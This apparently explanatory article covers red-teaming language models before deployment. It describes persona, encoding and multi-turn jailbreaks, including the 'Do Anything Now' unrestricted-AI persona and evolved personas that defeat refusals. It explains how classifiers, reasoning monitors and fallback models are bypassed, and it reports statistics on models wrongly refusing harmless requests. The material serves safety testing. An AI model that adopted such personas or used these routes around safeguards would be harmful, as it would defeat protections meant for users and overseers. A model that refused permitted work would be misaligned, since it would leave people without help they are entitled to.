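# Red-teaming language models before deployment: persona, encoding and multi-turn attacks, and how coverage is measured

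## What a red team tests before a language model is released

Red teaming a language model means attacking it, with its owner's permission, to find its failures before real attackers do. A company that offers a language model to the public usually trains it to decline certain requests, such as help with building a weapon or breaking into someone's computer. It then adds other safeguards against harmful output. The red team, which may be people, programs or both, tries to get the harmful output anyway. The findings help the company decide what to fix and whether to release the model.

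### From war games to chatbots

The term "red team" comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators attack classified systems as an enemy might. After the attacks of September 2001 the practice spread through the US government, which by then used it as much to counter groupthink as to test computer security.

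*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six early exercises, including tests of DeepMind's Gopher, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. The attackers were invited experts, crowds of paid workers or conference visitors, or other language models, and the problems they found depended partly on who they were. One crowd produced 38,961 attacks, which Anthropic published in full, but some of its members, under time pressure, kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so even a very large set of attacks can leave whole areas untested.

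Red teams have since automated part of the work. Franco (2026) ran a campaign against two Anthropic models with HackAgent, an open-source toolkit that uses one model to attack another, scores the replies and logs every attempt. The campaign covered 7,826 distinct harmful requests, more than a panel of experts could test by hand.

A US executive order in October 2023 also used the term, telling developers of the riskiest models to share their red-team results. The order is no longer in force, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024). Feffer and colleagues thought the order's definition of red teaming was strikingly vague because it didn't specify which flaws a team should look for, who should be on the team or how anyone should report the findings. They warned that red teaming comes close to "security theater" when it is offered as an answer to every risk. That worry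 seems fair, since the term could describe either an afternoon of typing prompts or months of work by specialists.

### One request through a deployment

Majumdar and colleagues instead complain that red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it. Users rarely interact with a model on its own. They use a deployment, which combines the model with its system prompt, filters, tools and account rules. Suppose a public library runs a chatbot that recommends detective novels, and its one rule is never to give away an ending. A reader types in the title of a novel and asks who the murderer is.

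The rule is in the **system prompt**, the standing instructions that the library wrote and that the model treats as more trustworthy than anything a user types. Software combines the system prompt, the earlier conversation, the reader's question and any results from tools, such as a catalogue search, into one long text, which is the model input.

An **input filter** scans the question before the model answers. It is usually a separate, much smaller program, and it might block a direct question about who the culprit is.

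If the question gets through, it reaches the **model**. The model's own safeguard is refusal training, in which its developer trains it on examples of declining such requests. Before answering, many recent models write working notes, called a chain of thought, that the user does not normally see.

A **reasoning monitor** checks those notes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models by the non-profit FAR.AI, recommends one because the notes may show that the model is about to comply even when the visible answer is in code or another language.

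The **output filter** comes last and checks the answer itself. It can catch the murderer's name however the reader asked for it, if the name appears in a form the filter can recognise. Account rules work over a longer period, so the library might suspend a reader who has tried forty times.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes classifiers that track the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. OpenAI applies these classifiers in higher-risk uses. If they detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check decides whether to block it. A fast classifier also checks every conversation, but only for whether it touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. Whatever it flags goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model that classifies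 the response using a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI also calls this second stage a reasoning monitor because the monitor itself reasons, whereas Timm and colleagues use the term for a different safeguard, which monitors the target model's reasoning.

The fast classifier comes first to save time and computing power. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* lists heavy use of both among the limitations of a similar safety reasoner. But anything the first stage misses never reaches the second. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports this problem in an early design, which used a gate to decide which requests needed defending against. In a test on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, the gate cleared 116 as safe, and these went on to the model with no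 added defence. The final design has no gate. It marks every user message as data rather than instructions, and has the model re-read every answer in a fresh context before release.

A safeguard can switch models instead of refusing a request. When the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detect a cybersecurity request that they should block, the deployment falls back to an older, weaker model, according to Anthropic. The company also sets these classifiers to block some harmless requests, and it widened this "safety margin" for Fable 5 so that fewer dangerous requests would get through.

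An attack can enter through any part of the model's input that the attacker can write. Timm and colleagues list the system prompt, the message history, the user's prompt, the tools and the follow-up messages. The reader on the library's web page controls little beyond the question and the follow-ups. A programmer with direct access to the model can often also write the system prompt and invent earlier turns in which the model seems to have already complied.

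A robustness figure for a language model means very little unless the tester states which layers of protection were switched on. Two tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate this. OpenAI ran the model without its production safeguards against a fixed set of hostile prompts, and it refused only 5.8% of those in the high-risk biology group. Timm and colleagues sent 1,500 attacks to the same model through its public interface, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, and found none that worked reliably across a whole domain of harmful requests. The two results do not measure how much the outer layers contribute, because the prompts and scoring differed and attacker models had written OpenAI's prompts specifically to break its earlier models.

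### Tests that resemble red teaming

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of questions that every model answers under the same scoring, which makes it good for comparing models. A red team searches for failures and may change its questions as it goes. The two can overlap, since anyone can save a red team's successful attacks and run them unchanged on the next model. OpenAI's hostile prompts are a benchmark of this kind, and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the same group of biology prompts. Some of that improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is surely real, but OpenAI itself points out that the older models were expected to score low on prompts designed to break them. A fair comparison would also include attacks developed against the new model.

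A **capability evaluation** measures what a model can do when unrestricted, so testers usually turn its safeguards off. It indicates how much harm the model could do, while a red team finds out how hard it is to get the model to do it. Anthropic's cybersecurity results show how much safeguards can affect what users can get from a model. Mythos 5 without safeguards scored far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing software exploits. Fable 5, whose classifiers hand such work to Opus 4.8, scored about the same as Opus 4.8.

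**Penetration testing**, in which testers try to break into a computer system, is the closest relative of red teaming in computer security. Red teaming, as Feffer and colleagues describe it, differs by starting from a particular adversary and mapping the weaknesses that adversary could use. With language models, the targets differ more plainly. A red team could get the library's chatbot to name the murderer without touching the servers and passwords that a penetration tester would attack.

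**Prompt injection** is harder to separate from jailbreaking. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as planting instructions that divert the model from its intended task, whereas a jailbreak aims to produce output that breaks safety rules. The distinction is clearest in indirect injection, where the instructions are in a web page or email that the model reads for a user, who is the victim rather than the attacker. OpenAI also counts a "direct" form, in which a user tries to override the system prompt. A reader who talks the chatbot out of the library's rule has arguably done both. OpenAI tests jailbreaks and injections separately, and a good score on one is no evidence about the other.

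### The attacks and the terms for them

Three families of attack turn up in nearly every test of this kind.

- **Persona attacks** ask the model to speak as someone to whom the rule seems not to apply. The reader might ask the chatbot to play the novel's detective, long retired and reminiscing about the case.
- **Encoding attacks** change the form of a request and keep its meaning, in the hope that a safeguard will not recognise it. The reader might put the question in Morse code.
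- **Multi-turn attacks** spread the request over a conversation, so that no single message gives it away. The reader might ask where each character was on the night of the murder until only one lacks an alibi.

Any of these that works is a **jailbreak**, which is an input or conversation that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The **attacker goal** is the harmful request itself, apart from the method used to get it answered. Here the goal is to get the murderer's name, so an attack that makes the chatbot give away the ending of another novel misses the goal, though it is still a problem for the library. A **technique** is one building block, such as a persona or an encoding. A **variant** is a complete attack with every choice fixed, including the wording of the persona and the particular code. Timm and colleagues, who call techniques "primitives", score variants because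 a technique can't be run until those choices are made.

A **judge** then decides whether the attack worked. The judge may be a person, a language model or a crude rule that searches the reply for phrases of apology. It should be independent of the safeguards under test. If the same classifier blocks answers and grades them, it will pass every answer it failed to block, and the defence will look perfect. The layered defence has a separate reviewer and judge for this reason.

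The judge's verdicts add up to an **attack success rate**. Lin and colleagues give the usual formula:

ASR = (1/|D|) × Σ I(Qᵢ)

Here D is the set of hostile queries, |D| is their number, and I(Qᵢ) equals 1 if the model complied with query Qᵢ and 0 if it did not. Studies disagree mainly about the judge used to determine I. The unit of measurement needs as much care. Suppose a red team makes twenty attempts at each of ten attacker goals, and ten of the 200 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per goal is 100% if each success fell on a different goal, but 10% if all ten fell on the same one. Readers given only the 5% figure can't tell whether the model eventually failed on every goal or on just one.

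An attack can also be **static**, meaning it is fixed in advance, or **adaptive**, meaning the attacker repeatedly tries something, looks at the target's reply and changes the next attempt in response. The number of messages does not determine which kind it is. Under the definition Timm and colleagues use, a scripted conversation is static if the attacker sends the same second message whatever the model answered, and so is an attack that another language model rewrote once without seeing any reply.

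### When a test finds nothing

Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, four private red-teaming organisations tried to jailbreak it. OpenAI gave them more access than an ordinary user gets, including feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required both a real gain in forbidden help and a model that still worked well enough to be useful. OpenAI's own automated search had even more access, including the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, and it found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with software exploits. OpenAI then added mitigations. The outside organisations and the automated search had different access, and they may have tested the model at different stages of repair.

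OpenAI does not take the lack of findings as proof of safety. It worries most about **universal jailbreaks**, single attacks that work on many forbidden requests, and considers it likely that some exist for any model built on deep learning. It says it aims to make them expensive to find. FAR.AI interprets its own results similarly. It found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one by its method, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000. The announcement adds that this is "not a certificate of safety".

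A test that finds nothing shows at least that the attacks tried failed against the layers tested, according to the judge used. Whether the result applies to other attacks depends on how similar they are to the ones the team tried, and nearly all possible attacks go untried. Timm and colleagues could have assembled more than 100 million variants from their list of 67 techniques. They ran 1,500, or less than 0.002%, and left out adaptive attacks entirely. The list also could not include techniques that nobody had yet described.

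## Setting the scope of a test

A team sets the scope of a red-team test by writing down, before it starts, which attackers to imitate, which harms to try to cause, which layers of the deployment to leave on, which languages and media to use, how many attempts to make, and what result should stop the release. A clean result holds only within that scope. If the team writes the scope down afterwards, it can always describe the test in a way that makes it look complete.

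Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to put a chat assistant on its website, using a language model rented from a developer. The assistant answers questions about medicines and tells customers whether their prescriptions are ready. It must not reveal one customer's prescriptions to another, help anyone get prescription medicines without a prescription, or give dangerous advice about doses. The chain hires a red team, which has to turn those rules into a practical test plan.

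### Attackers and their access

The pharmacy's most common attacker is probably a customer with a cold who wants antibiotics, has ten minutes and can only type into the box on the website. A thief after prescription records might have a program that sends thousands of messages. If the team imitates only the customer and finds no failures, the pharmacy still won't know whether the thief could succeed.

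Developers of the most capable models plan for more dangerous attackers. The cybersecurity threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes mid-tier nation states, terrorist groups and organised criminals. It gives priority to three operations: breaking into industrial control systems, building an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, and stealing billions from international banks. OpenAI also wanted to stop moderately skilled people with little money from attacking poorly protected targets in bulk.

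Testers' access matters as much as their skill. Timm and colleagues sent fixed attacks through the public interface and found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute had grey-box access, a partial view of the system's internals. OpenAI showed it the exact wording of the safety policies, the classifiers' labels in real time and the monitor's chain of thought. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

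The safeguards changed between rounds, so the two results don't isolate the effect of access. Real attackers would also lack the institute's view of the internals and would probably need longer. Still, the first result alone would have made the model look much safer than the second suggests.

### Harms, layers and media

A red team also needs to know what counts as harm. Anthropic has published a list of the harmful activities that Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to prevent and the harmless ones they are not. The harmless activities include patching, incident response and taking malware apart to see how it works, according to SecurityBrief UK, a trade publication. Without such a list, a tester who persuaded the model to analyse a computer virus would not know whether to report it.

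Whether a test finds a problem can depend on which layers of safeguards it includes. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio of the same underlying model with different safeguards turned on. An early version with the outer biological classifiers off rarely refused requests from SecureBio's benchmark on evading screening, while versions with the full production safeguards refused them throughout. Testing only the finished product would have missed that the model's own refusals had almost stopped working on this task. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the outer classifiers.

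The scope should also include any model that takes over requests from the one being tested. Claude Fable 5.1, like its predecessor, can hand a risky request to a weaker model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on that fallback model. Those tests would have recorded no successes if they had stopped at the handover.

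The pharmacy's customers may write in Polish or send a photograph of a label, and a test that finds no failures on typed English doesn't cover either case. OpenAI tests harmful combinations of text and images separately from its text-only attacks. In July, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which brings in universities, independent researchers and regional experts to supply some of the knowledge the company lacks. Someone who has worked in a Warsaw pharmacy will know euphemisms for sleeping tablets that a translated list of English prompts would leave out.

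### Attempts and the bar for release

Trying each attack once reveals little about how a model would withstand an attacker who tries it fifty times. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI therefore reports a worst-case score for attackers who adapt over a conversation. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's n attempts. The score can only stay level or fall as n grows, so readers can't interpret it unless the tester also states n.

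The last choice is which result should stop the release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve developers and found that nine of them set conditions for halting a deployment. Most policies tie their thresholds to what the model can do. A red team needs a more exact condition, such as "one confirmed disclosure of another customer's prescription stops the launch".

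A release standard of "no universal jailbreaks" would have blocked GPT-5.6's release, given what the UK institute expected. OpenAI released the model, arguing that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. That standard is defensible but much lower than many readers would guess from the effort OpenAI put into looking for jailbreaks.

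Anthropic has proposed a finer measure, a draft scale of jailbreak severity from CJS-0 to CJS-4. SecurityBrief UK reports that two of the scale's four criteria are how much capability the attacker gains and how broad the gain is. The scale lets a developer set a threshold at a particular level of severity. It also makes clean results easier to misread, since a report of no jailbreaks at the top level would not show how many less severe ones the testers found.

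Meeting the developer's own safety standard may not be enough. In its June 9 launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use". Within weeks, a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls on the model, as Poireault (2026) reported on July 1 in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure covers only the one technique.

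### What developers disclose

OpenAI's two cards describe effort in unusual detail. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and after repairs on none. The 0% applies only to that attack, and the same card reports that the UK institute succeeded with others.

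OpenAI reports 200,000 GPU-hours of testing for GPT-6 Astra. The figure covers one measured portion of the work, leaves out the computing power that the attacking models used, and comes after improvements that made those attackers more efficient, so it doesn't show that Astra had less testing. OpenAI reran old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them and searched for new methods. Only the search for new methods produced successful attacks, so a team that tested only known attacks and their variations would have found none.

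Half the prompts in Astra's fixed test came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of training, so memorisation is a less likely explanation for the scores. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak evaluations, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI sorts the fixed test by risk area (biology, violence and cybersecurity) rather than attack family, so readers can't tell from those scores whether personas work better than encodings on Astra.

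*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study, states its scope more clearly. According to its abstract, the HackAgent campaign against Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 used four attack families across ten categories of harm. Three judge models then voted on every apparent success.

Google publishes less of this kind of information. In a responsibility update, Google (2026) says that it red-teams both its models and its products. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* states that its content-safety results come from automated evaluations, not from human evaluation or red teaming. The card reports these results as changes from an earlier model, so a customer can see whether a score improved but not what attackers can still do.

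### Guidance from outside the laboratories

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends finishing a list of what the team will test and a set of scoring rules before testing starts. The paper comes from Scale AI, a company that red-teams models for developers and governments. Its list has eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate.

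Under those rules, graders first score the request from the prompt alone, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a victim. Graders also score the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that together form a tool count as a complete one.

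Scale's published comparison is narrower in scope than the testing the company recommends. In September 2026 it ran 1,849 prompts against six models, and the most compliant, an open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 44% of them. The closed models all stayed under 16%, and the two best under 1%. Every prompt was a single message, although Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as agents that write and run code. The two best models might do worse over a long conversation, which this test did not measure.

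*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes that developers publish results outsiders can compare. Developers would report performance on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and how easily attackers can get past the safeguards. They would report these results for each major deployment, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. The pharmacy therefore can't assume that its rented model has the protections described for the developer's own app. GovAI also acknowledges that current evaluations mostly test the model and leave out other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

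The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, which commits them to safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking. According to a passage that METR quotes, signatories also define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Developers still decide how many personas to try and how often to try them, so two companies could both comply after tests of very different breadth.

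### Legitimate requests

The red team has to include legitimate requests as well as attacks, and count each refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. If the test contains only attacks, a model that refuses everything gets the best possible result, an attack success rate of zero, even though it would be useless to a father who wants to know how much paracetamol his feverish child can have.

OpenAI's biology results show how misleading a test can be when it leaves out harmless requests. OpenAI scored GPT-5.4 at 96.1% safe on the most severe requests and the later GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.3%, but GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about 30% of harmless biology requests and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1%. The older model looks slightly better on the severe requests alone, but most people would choose the newer one for a school or a hospital. The trade-off isn't fixed, since GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.8% on the severe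 requests and wrongly refused only about 2% of the harmless ones.

SecureBio ran a similar check on Astra with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. OpenAI describes Astra as both safer and less prone to needless refusals. OpenAI's general evaluation supports both claims, but SecureBio's test supports only the claim about safety.

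Anthropic has had to change what Fable 5's safeguards block since releasing the model. At launch, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic. That average can hide large differences between users, since a biologist might trigger the safeguards every day and a novelist never. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It still barred sensitive work such as virology.

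Harmless requests unrelated to the forbidden subject make a poor control, since almost any model will answer them. Oathout and colleagues write four requests on one topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. The pharmacy's team could do this with sleeping tablets. The first customer asks whether the tablets are safe to take with wine. The second has left a packet on a train and asks what to do. The third asks how often the pharmacy replaces lost packets, and the fourth wants help falsely claiming to have lost one. The assistant should help the first two, may reasonably hesitate over the third and should refuse the fourth.

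The team should also test some harmless questions with the same personas and encodings as the attacks. Most people who tell a pharmacy that they are nurses are telling the truth. An assistant that refused anyone who mentioned a profession would do well against persona attacks but would fail to help these people.

### Counting the pharmacy's runs

The pharmacy's team chooses 60 attacker goals, 8 personas, 6 encodings and 5 multi-turn scripts. It runs each attack five times, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. The total number of runs depends mostly on how many techniques are combined in each attack.

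| What the team runs | Attacks per goal | Runs (× 60 goals × 5 repeats) |
|---|---|---|
| The plain request | 1 | 300 |
| Each technique alone | 8 + 6 + 5 = 19 | 5,700 |
| Every pair from different families | 48 + 40 + 30 = 118 | 35,400 |
| Every persona with every encoding and script | 8 × 6 × 5 = 240 | 72,000 |

If a person needs a minute to read each result, the 5,700 runs take 95 hours, or about twelve working days, and the 72,000 runs take 1,200 hours, or 150 working days. A judge model would be faster but would make errors of its own. The number of runs also understates the amount of reading, because every three-way attack includes a multi-turn script. With six messages per script, 72,000 runs would produce 432,000 replies.

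Testing in Polish as well as English doubles the number of runs, and repeating everything with the outer filters off doubles it again, so even the modest plan grows from 5,700 runs to 22,800. Putting 60 legitimate requests through the same 19 techniques, in one language and with the filters on, adds another 5,700. Few pharmacies would pay for the full three-way test under all these conditions, so the team would have to test only a sample of the combinations.

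Suppose the team tries each technique alone, five times on each of the 60 goals, and every attempt fails. The pharmacy still doesn't know whether a persona and an encoding would work together. Five failures are also weak evidence that a technique doesn't work on a goal, because an attack that works one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

### Severity or likelihood

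The table gives all 60 goals the same number of runs, which is hard to justify when some are far more dangerous or common than others. A team can choose its goals by how severe the harm would be or how often people are likely to attempt them.

OpenAI scopes its cybersecurity testing largely by severity. It starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent and works back to the help an attacker would need to cause them. A serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and if each one needed a new jailbreak, the effort would rise rapidly. OpenAI therefore worries more about universal jailbreaks than about tricks that work on a single task.

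Past conversations are a poor guide to the most harmful attacks because they contain so few of them. If one conversation in ten million were such an attack, a random sample of a million would have about a 90% chance of containing none, and a team that relied on the sample would probably leave these attacks out of its test.

The argument for choosing tests by likelihood is that ordinary failures affect more people, and testers can check predictions about them more directly than forecasts of catastrophic misuse. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply and used automatic labels to estimate how often it would break the rules. OpenAI predicted harassment violations in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns, and a rise in forbidden sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07%. A team looking only for catastrophic failures would probably have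 missed the rise in sexual content. When OpenAI applied the method to a model already in use, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

Attackers copy what works. If someone posts a persona that gets a pharmacy's AI assistant to read out other people's prescriptions, an attack that nobody tried last month may become the most common one within days. Past traffic can't show this in advance, which is a strong reason to choose which failures block the release by their severity. Likelihood is more useful for deciding how to divide the remaining test runs.

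The pharmacy should stop the launch if testing confirms even one disclosure of a stranger's prescriptions, however rarely the attack works. Many of the runs should simulate customers trying to get antibiotics improperly, because this will happen every winter. Requests for help with weapons are severe but unlikely to arrive through a pharmacy's website, and the model's developer has presumably tested for them. The team should still test a few, in case the developer's safeguards did not come with the rented model.

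## Persona attacks

Testers use "persona testing" for three different activities: telling the model to play a character, claiming to be somebody in particular, and writing attacks as an imagined user would. Reports can group all three under one heading, but a good result on one provides very little evidence about the others.

### Characters, claims and simulated users

An **assigned character** is a role that someone tells the model to play. For example, a library patron might ask the library's chatbot to be a retired detective. Red-teamers assign characters to test whether the model still follows its rules when it speaks in character.

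A **claimed identity** is who the user claims to be. For example, a reader might tell the chatbot that they are the novel's editor, who presumably knows the ending already. The chatbot is still a library chatbot, and the test measures how much it will reveal because of a claim it can't check. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful behaviour in models' reasoning, similarly uses one label for a change in who is speaking, which it calls persona adoption, and another for a change in who is asking.

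A **simulated user** is an imagined person whose point of view a tester or program adopts to write more varied attacks. The request is worded as that person would word it, but doesn't have to mention the persona. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) gave an automated attacker personas of red-teaming experts and ordinary AI users, and had it rewrite existing attacks from their points of view. Its attack success rate was up to 144.1% higher than that of an earlier automated method. This is a relative increase, to about 2.4 times the earlier rate, so it could mean a rise from 5% to 12% or from 30% to 73%.

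The change in wording may matter more to a red team than the gain. A later paper on the method, *PersonaTeaming* (2026), compared the vocabulary of successful attacks. Attacks from expert personas relied on words like "narrative" and "spin", while those from a stay-at-home mother persona relied on domestic words like "homemade". A team of only security specialists would probably write few attacks like the mother's.

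### Why playing a part can weaken refusal

Developers train a model to follow instructions and also to refuse harmful requests. A persona attack brings these aims into conflict. The attacker asks the model to play a character, which is normally a harmless request, but staying in character then seems to require the harmful answer. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), which compares 19 attacks and 15 defences, takes this account of competing objectives from Wei and colleagues (2023).

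Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, looked for the conflict inside the model. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then compared the model's internal states, or activations, as it read them. Subtracting the average state for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones gives a contrast, r. Doing the same with every request wrapped in role-play gives a second contrast, δ. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score for how much of the original contrast survives is:

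ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

A score is near 1 when the model still separates harmful from harmless requests as strongly as before, along the same direction, and near 0 when that separation has almost gone. When role-play succeeded, the separation stayed strong at the words of the request but weakened where the answer begins. The model had still detected the harm, but the signal had less influence on whether it refused. Reversing selected internal changes brought refusals back, which is good evidence that those changes help cause the compliance.

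The same experiment suggests that "persona attack" is a loose label. Chowdhury and colleagues split each role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations of including or omitting them. A part that had little effect alone could have a large effect when combined with the others. A tester who scores only the complete prompt therefore can't tell how much the persona contributed to the result.

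*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, offers a different explanation. It argues that a model trained to predict text learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users normally meet. On this view, a persona attack works by getting the model to simulate a different character.

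In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found some of this structure in three open-weight models. They had each model play 275 roles and recorded its average internal state in each. The main direction of variation among these states ran from roles such as bard and ghost to roles such as consultant and reviewer, and the default Assistant was near the consultant end. The **Assistant Axis** is the direction from the average state across roles to the default Assistant's state.

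The team then ran 1,100 persona jailbreaks, which produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The same kinds of question without a persona produced harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Pushing the models' internal states towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers, often because the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

This suggested a defence called activation capping, which sets a minimum for how Assistant-like the state may become:

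h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the internal state, v is the Assistant Axis and τ is the minimum. The formula raises the state's component along the axis to τ if it has fallen below that value, and otherwise changes nothing. On the two models for which Lu and colleagues report the best settings, capping cut harmful responses to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss on four tests of ability. Roughly two in five of the harmful responses remained, and the method requires access to the model's internals, which a customer renting a model rarely has.

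Distance from the Assistant can't be the whole explanation either. In one of the models, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers to later questions when playing the demon. Competing objectives alone don't obviously predict that difference, since both prompts are instructions to play a part. Both mechanisms probably operate, with the persona making the model less inclined to act as the Assistant and the particular character affecting its later answers.

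Jailbreaks that contain no character are the hardest evidence for the character view to explain. Attackers with access to an open-weight model's internals can search for near-gibberish strings that make it comply. Marks and colleagues doubt that such a string makes the model expect a more compliant Assistant. They think it exploits a bug that makes the model simulate the same Assistant badly. The string may simply force an agreeable opening, after which a compliant answer is the natural continuation.

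The gibberish may instead alter the model's representation of the Assistant in a way that people can't read. Tracking the Assistant Axis during such an attack might help decide between the two explanations. Either way, a red team shouldn't assume that a model that stays in character under persona attacks will also do so when given meaningless text.

### From shared prompts to evolved ones

The best-known persona prompts are the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) family, which cast the model as an AI without restrictions. Users shared these prompts online, where Shen and colleagues collected them for study. In 2023 Shah and colleagues automated the writing of personas, a method they called persona modulation. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shah and colleagues combined 15 personas with harmful requests and found that some raised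 the success rate. The jailbreaks that Lu and colleagues ran also come from Shah and colleagues' work.

Older persona prompts work less well than they used to. Luo and Han tried one of them, DAN, on 100 harmful goals, with five attempts at each, and counted the attack as successful on a goal if any attempt worked. They also made five attempts at each goal with the plain request.

| Model | Plain request | With DAN |
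|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 95% |
| Llama 3 | 16% | 57% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 1% |

On the last three models, persona prompts succeeded less often than plain requests. Luo and Han suspect that developers have trained newer models to resist these fixed personas. If so, a low score on DAN may mainly reflect training against that specific persona.

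Zhang and colleagues searched for personas that no developer could have seen. They began with 35 characters from novels and films and removed their names and backgrounds. In each round, a language model blended five pairs of personas and rewrote five others, and the researchers kept the 35 personas that produced the fewest refusals. After 40 rounds on GPT-4o-mini, the best persona cut the refusal rate on 520 harmful requests from 98.7% to 1.3%.

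Despite that result, the share of responses that a judge model considered harmful rose only from 4.8% to 5.0%. The model had mostly replaced refusals with evasive or harmless replies, so the refusal rate was a poor measure of harm. The persona was more effective when the researchers combined it with other techniques.

They also tested three defences. One added an instruction to the system prompt not to adopt a bad persona, another reworded the persona before the model read it, and the third used a prompt that puts safety ahead of helpfulness. These are the refusal rates on the 520 requests, where higher is safer:

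| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| Evolved persona, no defence | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Instruction to resist bad personas | 5.0% | 48.5% |
| Reworded persona | 30.2% | 26.7% |
| Safety-first prompt | 18.5% | 16.2% |

None of the defences restored half of the refusals. The instruction that helped GPT-4o most barely helped GPT-4o-mini, so a deployer would have to test a defence on the exact model it protects.

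The personas also transferred unevenly to other models. The one evolved on GPT-4o-mini cut GPT-4o's refusal rate to 1.5%, but Llama 3.1 8B still refused 87.5% of the requests.

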